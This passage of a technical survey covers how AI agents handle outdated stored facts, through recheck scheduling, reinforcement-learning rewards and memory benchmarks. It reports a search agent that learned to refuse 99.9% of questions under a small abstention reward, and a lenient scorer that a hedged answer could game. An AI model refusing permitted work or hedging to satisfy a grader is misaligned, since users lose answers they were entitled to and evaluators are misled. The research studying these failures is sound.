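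When visits are scarce, the best policy can be never to visit a page. In another of their examples, five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the crawler can make five visits a day across all of them. The best schedule visits the first four pages 1.15, 1.36, 1.35 and 1.14 times a day and never visits the fifth, which changes most often.

Cho and Garcia-Molina also crawled about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites every day for four months in 1999. From the rates of change they observed, they predicted how fresh a collection of 100 million pages would be if the crawler averaged one visit per page each month. The predicted freshness was 12% with proportional visits, 57% with equal visits and 62% with the best schedule. Proportional visits did badly because most of them went to the roughly 23% of pages that changed at least daily. A freshness of 12% corresponds to about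 one visit for every eight changes, so a page that changed once a year would be visited about once every eight years.

These policies all require visiting pages that may not have changed. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that up to 53% of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to unchanged pages.

An agent's situation differs from a crawler's in two ways. A crawler's freshness score weights every page and every moment equally, but an outdated cartridge price does no harm until the assistant orders a cartridge. The assistant can also look up the price when it needs it, whereas a search engine needs its copies before anyone searches. It therefore makes sense to check the price only when ordering, and to save regular checks for facts that change slowly and are harder to confirm at the last minute.

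### Facts that change and change back

The crawling model, like the formula for expiry times, assumes that a copy stays wrong once the original has changed. *ERRAND*, the September 2026 paper on rationing rechecks, drops this assumption.

Let *q* be the chance that the stored value is wrong now. Let *λ* be the rate at which the fact leaves its stored value, and *μ* the rate at which it returns. The chance *q* then grows at the rate *λ*(1 − *q*) and shrinks at the rate *μq*. These balance when *q* equals *λ*/(*λ* + *μ*), a long-run level written *q*∞. If the chance was *q*₀ at the last observation, then after a time *t* it is

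*q*(*t*) = *q*∞ + (*q*₀ − *q*∞)e^(−*κt*)

where *κ* = *λ* + *μ*. With *μ* = 0, the long-run level is 1, and a fact that was correct at the last check follows the one-way formula.

Suppose the cartridge normally costs $38, goes on sale after 30 days on average and returns to $38 after an average of 10 more. Then *λ* is 1/30, *μ* is 1/10 and *q*∞ is 25%. The table shows the chance that $38 is the wrong price:

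| Days since the last check | The check found $38 | The check found the sale price | The check found $38, one-way formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 64% | 15% |
| 30 | 25% | 26% | 63% |

A month after the last check, $38 is about 75% likely to be right, almost regardless of what that check found. Deleting the old price when the sale began would have discarded the assistant's best guess.

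### What one check is worth

If the agent doesn't check, it can either use the stored fact or withhold it. Let *ℓ* be the loss from using a stale fact, and *g* the benefit lost by withholding one that is still true. The expected loss is *qℓ* if the agent uses the fact and (1 − *q*)*g* if it withholds it. A sensible agent picks the smaller loss, and a check that is always right removes it. The value of the check is therefore

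min{*qℓ*, (1 − *q*)*g*}

Suppose *ℓ* is 10 and *g* is 4. At *q* = 0.05, a check is worth 0.5, because the fact is probably fine. At *q* = 0.9, it is worth 0.4, because the agent should already have stopped using the fact and the check would probably confirm that decision. The value peaks at about 2.9 when *q* = 4/14, or about 0.29.

A policy that always checks the most doubtful fact would check the one at *q* = 0.9 before the one at *q* = 0.29, although the second check is worth about seven times as much.

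### Free evidence, a price for checks, and suspension

ERRAND, the paper's scheduler, starts with evidence that doesn't require a recheck. It updates *q* whenever the agent's ordinary work shows whether a stored fact is true.

For facts that ordinary work doesn't reach, the software multiplies the value of one check by how often the agent is likely to use the fact while the result of the check stays relevant, then divides by the number of steps the check takes. It compares this value per step with a threshold, the minimum that currently justifies a check. The threshold rises when the agent is using up its allowance of checks and falls when it isn't, but never below a fixed minimum.

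Suppose the threshold is 1, and the cartridge's price and the backup server's location each have a 20% chance of being stale. With the same losses as before, checking either fact is worth 2 for each use. If the assistant will use the price three times and can check it in one step, the check is worth 6 per step, so the assistant does it. If the assistant will use the server's location once and needs three steps to check it, the check is worth only 0.67 per step, so the assistant postpones it.

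When a fact becomes too doubtful to use, ERRAND suspends it instead of deleting it. The fact no longer appears in the agent's prompt, but the software still compares it with whatever the agent observes. If an observation confirms the fact, the software restores it without using a recheck. If an observation gives a new value, the software stores that and keeps the old one as an earlier version, in case the fact changes back.

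Choosing a check requires only arithmetic on the few facts that a search returns, with no calls to a language model. It took about 40 milliseconds per step in the paper's simulation.

### How priced rechecks did in a simulation

The researchers tested ERRAND with the open model Qwen3-8B in a scripted world of sites, paths and characters. For each task, the agent had to reach a place or fetch and deliver an object. It started with 26 notes, all true, but some of the facts they recorded then changed without notice. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and the first 300 didn't count toward the results. Checking a fact took one step, plus the steps needed to reach the place where the agent could observe it.

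An agent that never rechecked its stored facts succeeded on 85.8% of steps that used a current fact and 6.3% of steps that used an outdated one.

The researchers compared several ways of spending the same allowance. Eager rechecking checks the most doubtful fact whenever the allowance permits. Periodic rechecking works through the facts on a fixed schedule, and random rechecking picks one by chance. The table shows overall success, the percentage of all relevant steps that succeeded, with three limits on checking steps:

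| Policy | Up to 6 per 100 steps | Up to 12 per 100 steps | Up to 24 per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rechecks | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| Random | 55.1 | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| Periodic | 58.1 | 61.4 | 64.9 |
| Eager | 57.8 | 61.9 | 66.2 |
| ERRAND | 65.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 |

At the middle limit, the study's standard setting, ERRAND beat eager rechecking by 10.0 points (95% interval 8.6 to 11.4). Eager rechecking did barely better than picking facts at random. With a limit of 6, ERRAND did about as well as eager rechecking with a limit of 24.

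With no limit, ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps on checks, after which no further check was worth the steps it would take. Eager rechecking used 70.7% of its steps on checks, yet its success rate was 4.5 points lower than ERRAND's at the standard limit.

The paper follows one note through a pair of runs. The note recorded the type of fuse a device needed, and that type changed at step 641. The eager agent had checked the note at step 503, when it was still correct, and then used up its allowance of checks on other facts. At step 720 it used the old value and its delivery failed. ERRAND never used a check on that note, but at step 690 it sent the agent to the same site to check a different fact, and the agent saw the new fuse type there. The delivery at step 722 succeeded. The researchers looked for a pair of runs with this contrast, so the case illustrates the method but isn't evidence that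 it usually works this way.

On the steps that used a stored fact, ERRAND succeeded 57.8% of the time and eager rechecking 56.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the 10-point overall gain must therefore come from other steps, or from a change in which facts the agent used. The advantage on stored-fact steps was clearer, at 4.9 points, in a version where more tasks depended on places the agent rarely passed.

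### Which parts of the method matter

The researchers removed one part of ERRAND at a time, with three runs for each version. The largest loss, 13.0 points, came from uncalibrated beliefs, where the software adjusted *q* the same way whether an observation confirmed or contradicted a fact. This shows that the pricing depends on the estimates, but the fault is too severe to show how much loss a moderate error would cause. In a separate comparison at equal spending, the version with this fault did no better than eager rechecking.

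Assuming that facts never change back lowered performance by 5.0 points, and ignoring free evidence about suspended facts lowered it by 3.1. Ranking facts by age alone lowered it by 6.6 points, although the interval for that loss just included zero.

A second simulated world, built around software tools, tested what happens when the rate of change differs from what a designer expected. One policy rechecked each kind of fact on a schedule based on published half-lives. The researchers then varied the true rate of change over a tenfold range:

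| Policy | Overall success, slowest change | Middle | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed half-lives | 68.3% | 58.2% | 46.7% |
| Eager | 66.0% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| ERRAND | 69.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| ERRAND with the true rates | 71.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% |

The fixed schedule worked well when its half-lives were roughly right. When facts changed faster, it kept rechecking the facts that were due rather than those that had changed, and it scored well below eager rechecking. ERRAND adjusted to what the agent observed and stayed within three points of the version that had the true rates.

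Another policy had perfect information about which facts were stale but used it only to hide them. It had the highest success rate of any policy on steps that used a stored fact, 70.9%, but its overall success rate was only 53.8%, barely above the 51.1% with no rechecks. Hiding the note about a closed path stops the agent from trying that path, but the agent still doesn't know which path is open. Similarly, an assistant that knows the Alder Street address is stale still needs the new address to send a parcel. In the FrozenLake game, hiding stale notes was enough because the prompt already contained the current map.

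The simulation suits ERRAND in some respects. A script switched each fact between its stored value and another, as the formula assumes. The checks were accurate and took little effort once the agent reached the right place. The researchers supplied all the notes at the start, and they say the method is untested on notes that an agent writes from its own experience. The benefit also depended on the model. With a smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, ERRAND gained only 2.1 points over eager rechecking.

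A real assistant would also need values for *ℓ* and *g*, and a penalty for each question to the developer that accounts for more than the single step the question takes.

### When it pays to save checks for later

Careful scheduling matters only when checks are scarce. In further simulations without a language model, *ERRAND*'s ranking had no advantage when the allowance covered every worthwhile check. With a tight allowance, its advantage grew from about 2 points to 11 as ordinary work provided evidence about fewer of the facts.

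Di, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Check External State?*, found a similar boundary with stored intentions, which are instructions to act once some condition holds. In their example, an agent must release an order once a supplier's website shows that an inspection has passed. Even if the agent remembers the instruction perfectly, it still has to keep checking the website.

One way to choose which memories to recheck is to train a small statistical model to predict whether a check would improve the agent's current decision. In simulation, checking every relevant memory took about 195 checks a week. Using the trained model reduced this to 89, with almost the same F1 score (0.819 instead of 0.820).

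When limited to 10 or 21 checks a week, this method used up its allowance in every week of a 30-week test. It then missed a total of 544 useful opportunities to check with the lower limit and 277 with the higher one. Di and colleagues therefore trained another model on schedules that a program had worked out with knowledge of the whole week. When running, the model used only the information available so far, but it had learned when to save checks for later. It scored 1.9 to 2.6 points higher than the best hand-written schedule, which concentrated some of its checks around the expected times. Checking at regular intervals took 3.5 to 4.7 times as many checks to do as well.

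Only a small part of that gain seems to come from looking ahead. The team tested this by training an otherwise identical version on schedules based only on the current step. With a limit of 21 checks a week, looking ahead added 0.4 points under ordinary demand and 0.8 points when more events competed for the same checks. With limits of 31 and 42 checks a week, it made no difference. A designer can therefore start with a simple rule based on whether a check would help now, and add planning only if the agent regularly runs out of checks.

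### What models check when they choose for themselves

A designer could also skip the calculation and let the language model choose, but the model can do worse than choosing at random. In Nakayashiki's experiment with the withdrawn ban on a discount, models had two lookups for six notes, so a random choice would have included the note about the ban a third of the time. In the main run, the six models looked it up in only 20.1% of cases, compared with 66.9% when the same note didn't mention a ban. The experiment doesn't explain why, but Nakayashiki's earlier work found that models mostly check the notes that support the plan they already have.

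After the ban was withdrawn, the models' decisions followed the outdated note in 77.3% of cases. When Nakayashiki replaced one of each model's two choices with the note about the ban, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. In ten other models, the same change raised it from 92 to 247 out of 250.

The models also included the ban more often when they were allowed more lookups: in 5.3% of cases with one, 17.0% with two, 41.7% with three and 88.7% with four. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note didn't measurably help. Three of the six sources had changed, and a date alone didn't show which change affected the decision.

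It worked much better to add one sentence to the instructions telling the models to prefer notes that limit one of the options under consideration. With two lookups, the number of decisions that followed the current record rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar sentence telling them to prefer the oldest notes had no effect.

Like *ERRAND*'s formula, the successful rule directs checks to notes that could change the decision, but it ignores how likely each note is to be stale. In this test, only three notes stated a limit, and the stale one applied to the most tempting option. If the stale note had been the supplier's address, the rule would have sent the checks to other notes.

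## Training agents to handle outdated memories

Language models often choose the wrong notes to recheck, but training could change what they do by default. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software gives each attempt a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent with a memory store needs three skills:

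- Overwriting: the developer says they have moved to Portland, and the agent replaces the Seattle address in its notes.
- Rejecting: the agent retrieves a note about a parcel locker in Seattle, sees that the order is going to Portland, and ignores the note.
- Rechecking: nothing suggests that the developer has moved, and the agent decides whether confirming the address is worth a question.

Researchers have trained language models to overwrite and reject outdated memories, with modest results. Di and colleagues trained a small scheduler to decide when to check outside sources, but no one appears to have trained a language model to spend resources rechecking its own stored facts.

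### Overwriting facts in short notes

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) presents a training environment for overwriting outdated facts. Patel, who works at Vrin, a company that sells memory software, released the environment in June. The agent reads chat sessions one at a time. After each session it rewrites its notes, which are limited to 300 characters in most tests, and it never sees the session again. At the end, it uses only the notes to answer a question about something that changed.

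To measure how much accuracy the short notes cost, Patel used 78 questions about updated facts from LongMemEval:

| Model | Whole conversation in the prompt | Short notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 answered 13 questions correctly only when it had the whole conversation and one only when it had the notes, so the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0033). But Patel didn't ask about facts that had stayed the same, so the test can't distinguish a failure to overwrite from ordinary forgetting. In both errors the paper quotes, the agent had lost the fact altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about Rachel.

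Patel then tested longer histories with GPT-4.1-mini on 25 of the questions. When the history grew from about 2 sessions to 48, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on notes from 300 characters to about 7,150 left accuracy at 28%, as the model got four more questions right but missed four it had previously answered correctly. Patel concludes that more memory doesn't help, but with so few questions, the result is compatible with a gain or loss of roughly 20 percentage points. The extra sessions were also about other subjects, so the test measures the effect of having more to read, but not of a fact changing more often.

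The reward has two parts:

*r* = *r*_current + *λr*_stale

The first term is 1 if the final answer contains the current value and 0 otherwise. The second is −1 if the answer contains an old value, and *λ* sets how much that counts. The reported training run used only the first term, so it rewarded only a correct final answer. The scoring program looks for the current value anywhere in the answer, so "Chicago or Atlanta" would have earned full marks when the user now lives in Atlanta. The second term would discourage that hedge, but the program looks for old values in the same way, so it would also penalise the correct answer "You moved from Chicago to Atlanta".

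Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each task several times (eight here), and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The 2,000 training episodes came from templates. In one, the user says "I recently settled in Chicago", chats about a trip and a book, announces a move to Atlanta, and then talks about a desk, the weather and a recipe.

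The average reward on these episodes rose from 0.66 to 0.97. The run stopped automatically at step 175 because nearly every attempt succeeded and GRPO had no better ones to reinforce. The model answered 7 of the 78 LongMemEval questions correctly before training, 7 after 100 steps, 10 after 150 and 13 at the end.

The paper's heading for this result, "Training closes the gap", goes well beyond the evidence. The rise from 7 to 13 correct answers comes from a single run and would be statistically significant only if the trained model still got the original seven right. If it lost one, an exact paired test would give a p-value of about 0.07, and the paper doesn't report the overlap. Patel also didn't test this model with the whole conversation in its prompt, so the size of its gap is unknown. The trained model's 16.7% is far below the 57.7% that GPT-4.1-mini scored with the same notes and scoring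 program.

Patel also contrasts training with using a bigger model, saying that a bigger model doesn't fix the problem. But GPT-5.4 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.1 with short notes, and its gap was 15 points instead of 27. Training added 7.7 points to a much weaker model. The run suggests that practice on simple synthetic updates can carry over to more natural conversations. A comparison run on episodes where nothing changes would show whether the model learned to overwrite outdated facts or just to take better notes.

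### Rewarding each change to the store

When the only reward comes after the final answer, every memory edit shares the credit or blame. Suppose the assistant correctly replaces the Seattle address but later deletes the port number it needs for the final answer. The failure then counts against both edits.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Memory*, address this with VerMem, an agent that can add, update or delete stored records and control what is in its prompt. During training, each operation gets the signal

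*A* = *A*_local + *A*_global − *c*

A verifier scores each operation for the local part, including whether an update agrees with the new evidence or a deletion was justified. The software compares this score only with those of other operations of the same kind, such as one update with another. The global part compares whole attempts at a task, giving equal weight to a correct answer, good use of evidence, efficiency, and a final memory that agrees with what the agent observed. An outdated record may stay in the history if its status is clear. The last term, *c*, penalises violations such as unsupported updates and unjustified deletions.

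When trained without the verifiers, VerMem with Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.1 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. This rose to 58.3 with only the local scores added, 60.2 with only the global score, and 62.8 with both. The average across five tests rose from 41.8 to 48.0. Each figure is the average of three runs.

These results support scoring individual operations, but they don't show that VerMem handles changed facts better. Its memory started empty for each task, and the team didn't test it on conflicting memories. A designer could use VerMem's scores in episodes like Patel's, where the software can identify exactly which record each update should replace.

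### Rejecting a memory that doesn't fit

In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge a memory before using it. The agent stores advice from earlier attempts along with a description of the situation that produced it. When it retrieves advice, it compares the old situation with the present one, then writes guidance that fits the present, or an "empty" marker if the advice doesn't apply. An attempt earns 10 points if the task succeeds, 0 if it fails, and up to 0.1 more for following the required format. The model gets no direct reward for rejecting bad advice, so it has to learn to do this from whether the task succeeds.

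The researchers tested the agent on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also switched off parts of the trained system:

| Training and use of memory | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no memory | 76.4% | 66.1% |
| MemHarness, memory switched off for the test | 83.0% | 73.6% |
| MemHarness, memories used without judgement | 79.6% | 74.6% |
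| MemHarness, memories adapted or rejected | 85.2% | 75.6% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training remained when the agent had no memory. Judging the memories added about two points. On ALFWorld, using memories without judging them was worse than having none, as in several of the earlier experiments with stale records.

A further test looked at rejection directly. The researchers took 1,000 situations from each environment in which a memory applied and had GPT-5.1 change one detail so that it no longer did. In one, the memory advised clicking "Buy Now" once a T-shirt met all the requirements, including a price below $50. The edit raised the price from $19.99 to $59.99, and the agent rejected the advice and went back to searching. These are the results for all the situations:

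| Situation | Memory kept unchanged | Memory adapted | Memory rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, original | 46.0% | 53.4% | 0.6% |
| ALFWorld, edited | 37.3% | 56.3% | 6.4% |
| WebShop, original | 0.0% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| WebShop, edited | 0.0% | 21.2% | 78.8% |

The agent responded only weakly to the edits. In ALFWorld, it repeated the advice unchanged in more than a third of the situations where the advice no longer applied. In WebShop, it rejected nearly three quarters of the advice that did apply, so most of its rejections there were unrelated to the edits. Adapting the advice may have been a good response to some edits, but the test recorded only the type of response, not its quality. The test also didn't include an untrained model, so it can't show how much of the agent's ability to respond to the edits came from training.

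*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate memory agent that watches another agent work, keeps notes on the task, and at each step either sends a short reminder or stays silent. On a set of command-line tasks, the working agent's average reward was 0.709 without a memory agent and 0.693 with an untrained Qwen3.5-27B in that role. The reward rose to 0.720 after Qwen learned to imitate a stronger memory agent, and to 0.734 after further training with GRPO. On Terminal-Bench, a different set of 85 command-line tasks, the trained memory agent raised the success rate from 37.6% to 41.1%, or about three more tasks. The team at Meta calls this preliminary. The work addresses whether a note is useful at a given moment, and none of the tests isolated notes that had become false.

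Sun and He trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 as StateAuditor's checker, to spot outdated assumptions in drafts, but it didn't match the much larger model it was meant to replace. They generated scenarios from a list of possible changes, so they knew the right label for every draft without using another model to label it. To discourage needless corrections, they made 35% of the drafts correct.

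### Learning to pay for information

When a fact changes without notice, an agent has to use resources to find out that its memory is outdated. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) describes simpler learning programs that choose an action at each step and decide whether to measure the result or rely on their own estimate. A program's score is its total reward minus the penalties for measuring. In *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) apply a similar method to language models, rewarding accurate answers and penalizing each search.

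A model trained with a penalty for checking may still not learn when to check. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) had Qwen3-8B load data files in an unspecified format. The model could run tests that revealed parts of the format, or run its code and see whether it worked. The file's name hinted at the format, and the relative penalties for tests and code runs varied from task to task. After reinforcement learning with these penalties in the reward, the model always ran a test before trying its code, even on tasks where running the code carried a smaller penalty than a test.

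The researchers then trained a tiny separate model to estimate the likely format from the file's name, and put its probabilities in the prompt. Trained with this information, the agent adjusted its behaviour to the costs. Average reward rose only slightly, from 0.259 to 0.268. Stating the probabilities had a clearer effect in a simple game where the model had to find a prize in one of three boxes. Without further training, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt included the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't.

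A stored fact's age and typical rate of change play the same role as the file's name. The agent's software could use them to calculate the chance that the developer's address is outdated and show that chance beside the address, so the model wouldn't have to learn the rate from rewards.

Agents also have difficulty learning from a task's outcome which of several facts mattered. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies tasks whose outcome depends on a combination of hidden events, each partly predicted by an earlier cue. If each of three cues has a correlation of 0.6 with its event, the outcome has a correlation of only 0.6³, or about 0.22, with the three cues combined, and none with any single cue. Agents that learned only from outcomes did no better than agents without memory, and scored 0.25 to 0.32 below the best possible score on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents that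 also learned from paid audits, which revealed individual events, came within 0.07 of the best possible score. With a Qwen2.5 language model, the audits improved the score by about 0.2.

Those events came from a simulated task rather than a memory store, but the lesson should apply to stored memories too. A training simulator can track which facts it has changed, so after each attempt it could provide the learning algorithm with a list of the agent's memories that were stale.

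### A proposed reward for rechecking

The following reward combines these ideas. It is a proposal that nobody has tested:

*R* = *v* − *θS* − *cN* − *dF*

The agent earns the task value *v* if its action goes through, even if the action was wrong, as with the payment to a stranger. *S* is 1 if the agent acted on a stale fact and 0 otherwise, and *θ* is the harm, including the lost value of the task. *N* is the number of checks, and *c* is the penalty for each. *F* is 1 if the agent refused needlessly, and *d* is the penalty for doing so. A refusal is needless if the stored fact was still true or an available check would have supplied the current one.

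Suppose *v* is 10, *θ* is 50, *c* is 1 and *d* is 5. The developer's address has a 10% chance of being stale, and asking the developer once always produces the right address. Acting at once then earns 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 5 on average, checking first earns 10 − 1 = 9, and declining earns −5. In general, checking is better than acting at once when the chance of staleness is above *c*/*θ*, or 2% here. An untrained gate such as AMV-Guard calculates the same kind of comparison explicitly.

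The table shows the average reward for each choice when parts of the formula are missing:

| Reward | Act at once | Check first | Decline | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5 | 9 | −5 | Checks if the risk is above 2% |
| No harm term | 10 | 9 | −5 | Never checks |
| No cost for checks | 5 | 10 | −5 | Always checks |
| No task value or refusal penalty | −5 | −1 | 0 | Always declines |

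Either the task value or the refusal penalty is enough to keep a skilled agent from refusing constantly, but a beginner needs both. Suppose that early in training the agent still sends 20% of its parcels to the wrong address after checking, and that *θ* applies to those errors too. Checking first then earns 10 − 0.2 × 50 − 1 = −1. Without a refusal penalty, refusing earns 0, so the agent learns to refuse before it has learned to do the task. With the penalty, refusing earns −5, which is worse than −1, so the agent keeps trying.

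*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a collapse of this kind in a search agent. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.05, so the agent should have refused only when its chance of being right was below 5%. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B refused 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly. With no reward for refusing, it answered 49.3% correctly. The collapse didn't occur when the model first learned from 5,000 worked examples, even with a refusal reward of 0.2. An agent that has to learn to recheck stored facts should probably start with worked examples too.

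The penalties also determine how much risk the agent takes when no check is available. *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain, analyses a common reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so the model should abstain whenever *p* is below 50%, whatever the stakes. Under the proposed reward, the agent should act without a check only if the chance of staleness is below (*v* + *d*)/(*θ* + *d*). This threshold is 27% with the numbers above, but 3% if the harm is 500 instead of 50.

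Standard GRPO could undo this pricing by rescaling the rewards. The version that *MemHarness* uses subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts check the address and four don't. If the address is current, the rewards are 9 for checking and 10 for not checking, which become −1 and +1. If it is stale, the rewards are 9 and −40, which become +1 and −1. Saving a $1 check therefore counts as much as avoiding a $49 loss, and because the address is current in 90% of episodes, the agent learns not to check. Without the division, the signals would be ±0.5 for a current address and ±24.5 for a stale one, so the rare stale cases would outweigh the common current ones.

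Training episodes should vary as much as the decisions the agent will face. Most stored facts should stay current, as they do in ordinary use, because if every fact had changed, the best policy would be to always check. Some changes should come with evidence and others without, and some facts should have no available source to check. The harm from acting on an outdated fact and the effort of checking should also vary, and the prompt should state both. Without this variety, the agent could earn a high reward by learning one fixed habit, such as asking about the address before every order of printer paper.

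## Testing whether an agent handles outdated memories

A simulator that keeps a list of the facts it has changed can test an agent as well as train one. A test for the developer's assistant could run like this:

1. Choose tasks that the agent can do sometimes but not always. Ren and Zhang required their models to solve between 35% and 85% of a small set of trial tasks. Anand and colleagues gave their workflow test to a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which completed none of 256 tasks, so they couldn't tell which features made a task harder for it.
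2. Let the agent learn facts through ordinary work and conversation, and let its own software write the records. If the researchers supply finished notes, the test can't detect errors in writing.
3. Change some facts and announce the changes, either directly or through a remark like the one about the lease. Change others silently in the simulated shop or server. Leave a matched set of similar facts unchanged.
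4. Give the agent later tasks that depend on these facts. Include direct questions, everyday requests and, as in *STALE*, questions that take the old fact for granted.
5. Record every recheck and refusal. Read the outcome from the simulated world, such as which address the parcel went to, and not from the agent's own account.
6. Run the same tasks in a copy of the world where nothing changes, and again with the comparison agents described below.

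### Controls and the errors they catch

The unchanged copy separates the effect of a change from the difficulty of the task and the benefit of practice. In Ren and Zhang's experiment, success with ordinary retrieval memory fell from 78.4% before the change to 18.4% after it, but rose from 78.6% to 83.4% over the same attempts when nothing changed. The effect of the change is the difference between these two differences:

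(18.4 − 78.4) − (83.4 − 78.6) = −64.8 points

The same calculation for an agent without memory gives −2.8 points, so the changed tasks were only slightly harder in themselves.

When a test changes the world, its answer key has to change too. AppWorld's original scoring program compares results with the old data and would have marked correct behaviour as failure, so Ren and Zhang recalculated the right result for every changed world. In 40 of 678 tasks, they found that a background change meant to be irrelevant altered the right result when combined with the main change.

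The wording of a record must not reveal which version is outdated. Yadav uses an automatic check to reject any scenario in which either version contains a word such as "old", "current" or "deprecated". An earlier set of scenarios had marked old facts with the tag "[OUTDATED]". Removing the tag lowered accuracy by 14 points for one baseline, a search whose results a language model reorders, and by 18 points for another. MemStrata lost only 4 points. The baselines had relied on the tag, but real stores rarely contain such tags.

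Repeated names can also make a test too easy. One method in Murshed's test treated statements with the same full name as versions of one fact and kept only the newest. It ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions, but this fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. A test should vary the order of notes too. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, placing the stale note first made the smallest model follow it 22 points more often and the largest model 11 points less often.

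An agent could avoid stale facts by deleting everything that resembles a changed fact. A test can detect this error if it includes similar facts that are still true. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new one and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. With Qwen2.5-14B making the decisions, the rebuilt version deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of facts, a search then returned no version at all.

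Tests of silent changes can also include irrelevant changes, to check whether the agent rejects notes that are still valid. Ren and Zhang's own method saves each note with a few read-only lookups that confirm the facts behind it, and repeats those lookups before using the note. It rejected none of 3,271 valid notes after changes to unrelated songs, messages and contacts. In a simpler simulation, a method that compared too much of the world's state rejected 41.3% of valid notes for one type of query.

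However, the researchers had written those lookups by hand for known types of task. They also held back 87 tasks of unfamiliar types, for which a language model had to write the lookups. On these tasks, the agent succeeded in 55.9% of attempts after a change, about the same as with no memory (55.2%), although each success cost 23% less. Holding back some types of task shows whether a method works beyond the cases it was built for.

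The comparison agents answer different questions:

- An agent with no memory shows whether memory is worth having. It also measures how much the model can guess or already knows. Without any stored facts, Murshed's two models still answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly.
- An agent with perfect labels for stale facts shows how much better detection could help. Ren and Zhang's method reached 70.6% after a change and perfect detection reached 71.9%, so most of the remaining failures had other causes.
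- An agent that checks every fact shows whether choosing checks carefully saves anything. In Ren and Zhang's tasks it saved almost nothing, because nearly every lookup was far cheaper than solving the task again. A test of checking policies needs some expensive checks, such as questions to the developer.
- An agent with a fixed expiry time represents the simplest remedy. In a longer test where changes came at irregular times, notes that expired after three attempts gave 82.2% success overall. A version of Ren and Zhang's method gave 90.8% at about 40% lower cost per success.

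All the agents should do equally well on the first attempt, because none of them has a memory yet. In Ren and Zhang's test, however, the agent with ordinary retrieval succeeded in 55.0% of first attempts at tasks that required an action, while the agent with their method succeeded in 47.0%. Ren and Zhang attribute the gap to a difference in the prompts.

The same tasks show why success rates aren't enough. After a change, ordinary retrieval had the highest completion rate at 43.3%, compared with 40.6% for the paper's method and 37.1% for no memory. But the agent using ordinary retrieval acted on the wrong target in 143 of its 849 attempts, for example by paying the wrong person, while the other two agents did so once each.

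Trying the test on programs with known weaknesses also helps, because a test that can't tell such programs apart can't diagnose a language model. Anand and colleagues used one program that remembered only two values and another that chose steps in a random order. A test for outdated memory could use one program that never checks its records, one that checks all of them and one that rejects every old record.

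### What update questions test and what they miss

Many memory systems have reported scores on *LongMemEval* (2024), which covers five abilities: finding facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, handling updates, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. In an update question, a later session updates a fact from earlier in the chat history, and the agent has to give the newer value, such as the city Rachel most recently moved to. The histories run to about 115,000 tokens, so the questions test whether a memory system keeps an update and finds it in a long history.

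A test that always states the new value somewhere in the conversation can't measure how an agent handles facts that change without notice, because the agent never has to decide whether a stored fact is worth rechecking. If the test only asks questions, it also can't show whether the agent acts on the updated fact. An agent that can state a user's new address may still send a parcel to the old one.

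As in Patel's experiment, a wrong answer may also come from ordinary forgetting. Each question in *LongMemEval* comes only once, at the end of the history, so the results can't show when the agent lost the fact.

### AgingBench and four kinds of decline

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ask an agent the same questions as its conversation history grows. Their test, AgingBench, covers six kinds of assistant, including one that tracks a user's budget and diet and one that helps plan software. A program inserts facts into simulated conversations and computes the right answer at each point, so no language model has to judge the answers. The test came out in May, and a later revision added newer models.

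The main experiments used histories of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with questions at ten points from session 8 onward. Zhu and colleagues measure four kinds of decline:

- **Compression:** the software drops a fact when it writes or rewrites its notes. The score is the share of sampled facts missing from memory at session 50.
- **Interference:** the fact is still in memory, but similar ones get in the way, such as a cousin's library card number when the user asks for their own. The score is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still stored.
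- **Revision:** a value has changed, and the agent gives a version other than the current one. The score is the share of changed facts where this happens.
- **Maintenance:** an operator changes the system, and facts disappear. In the test, a different model takes over the writing of the memory at session 30. The score is the extra share of stored facts lost compared with an identical run without the replacement.

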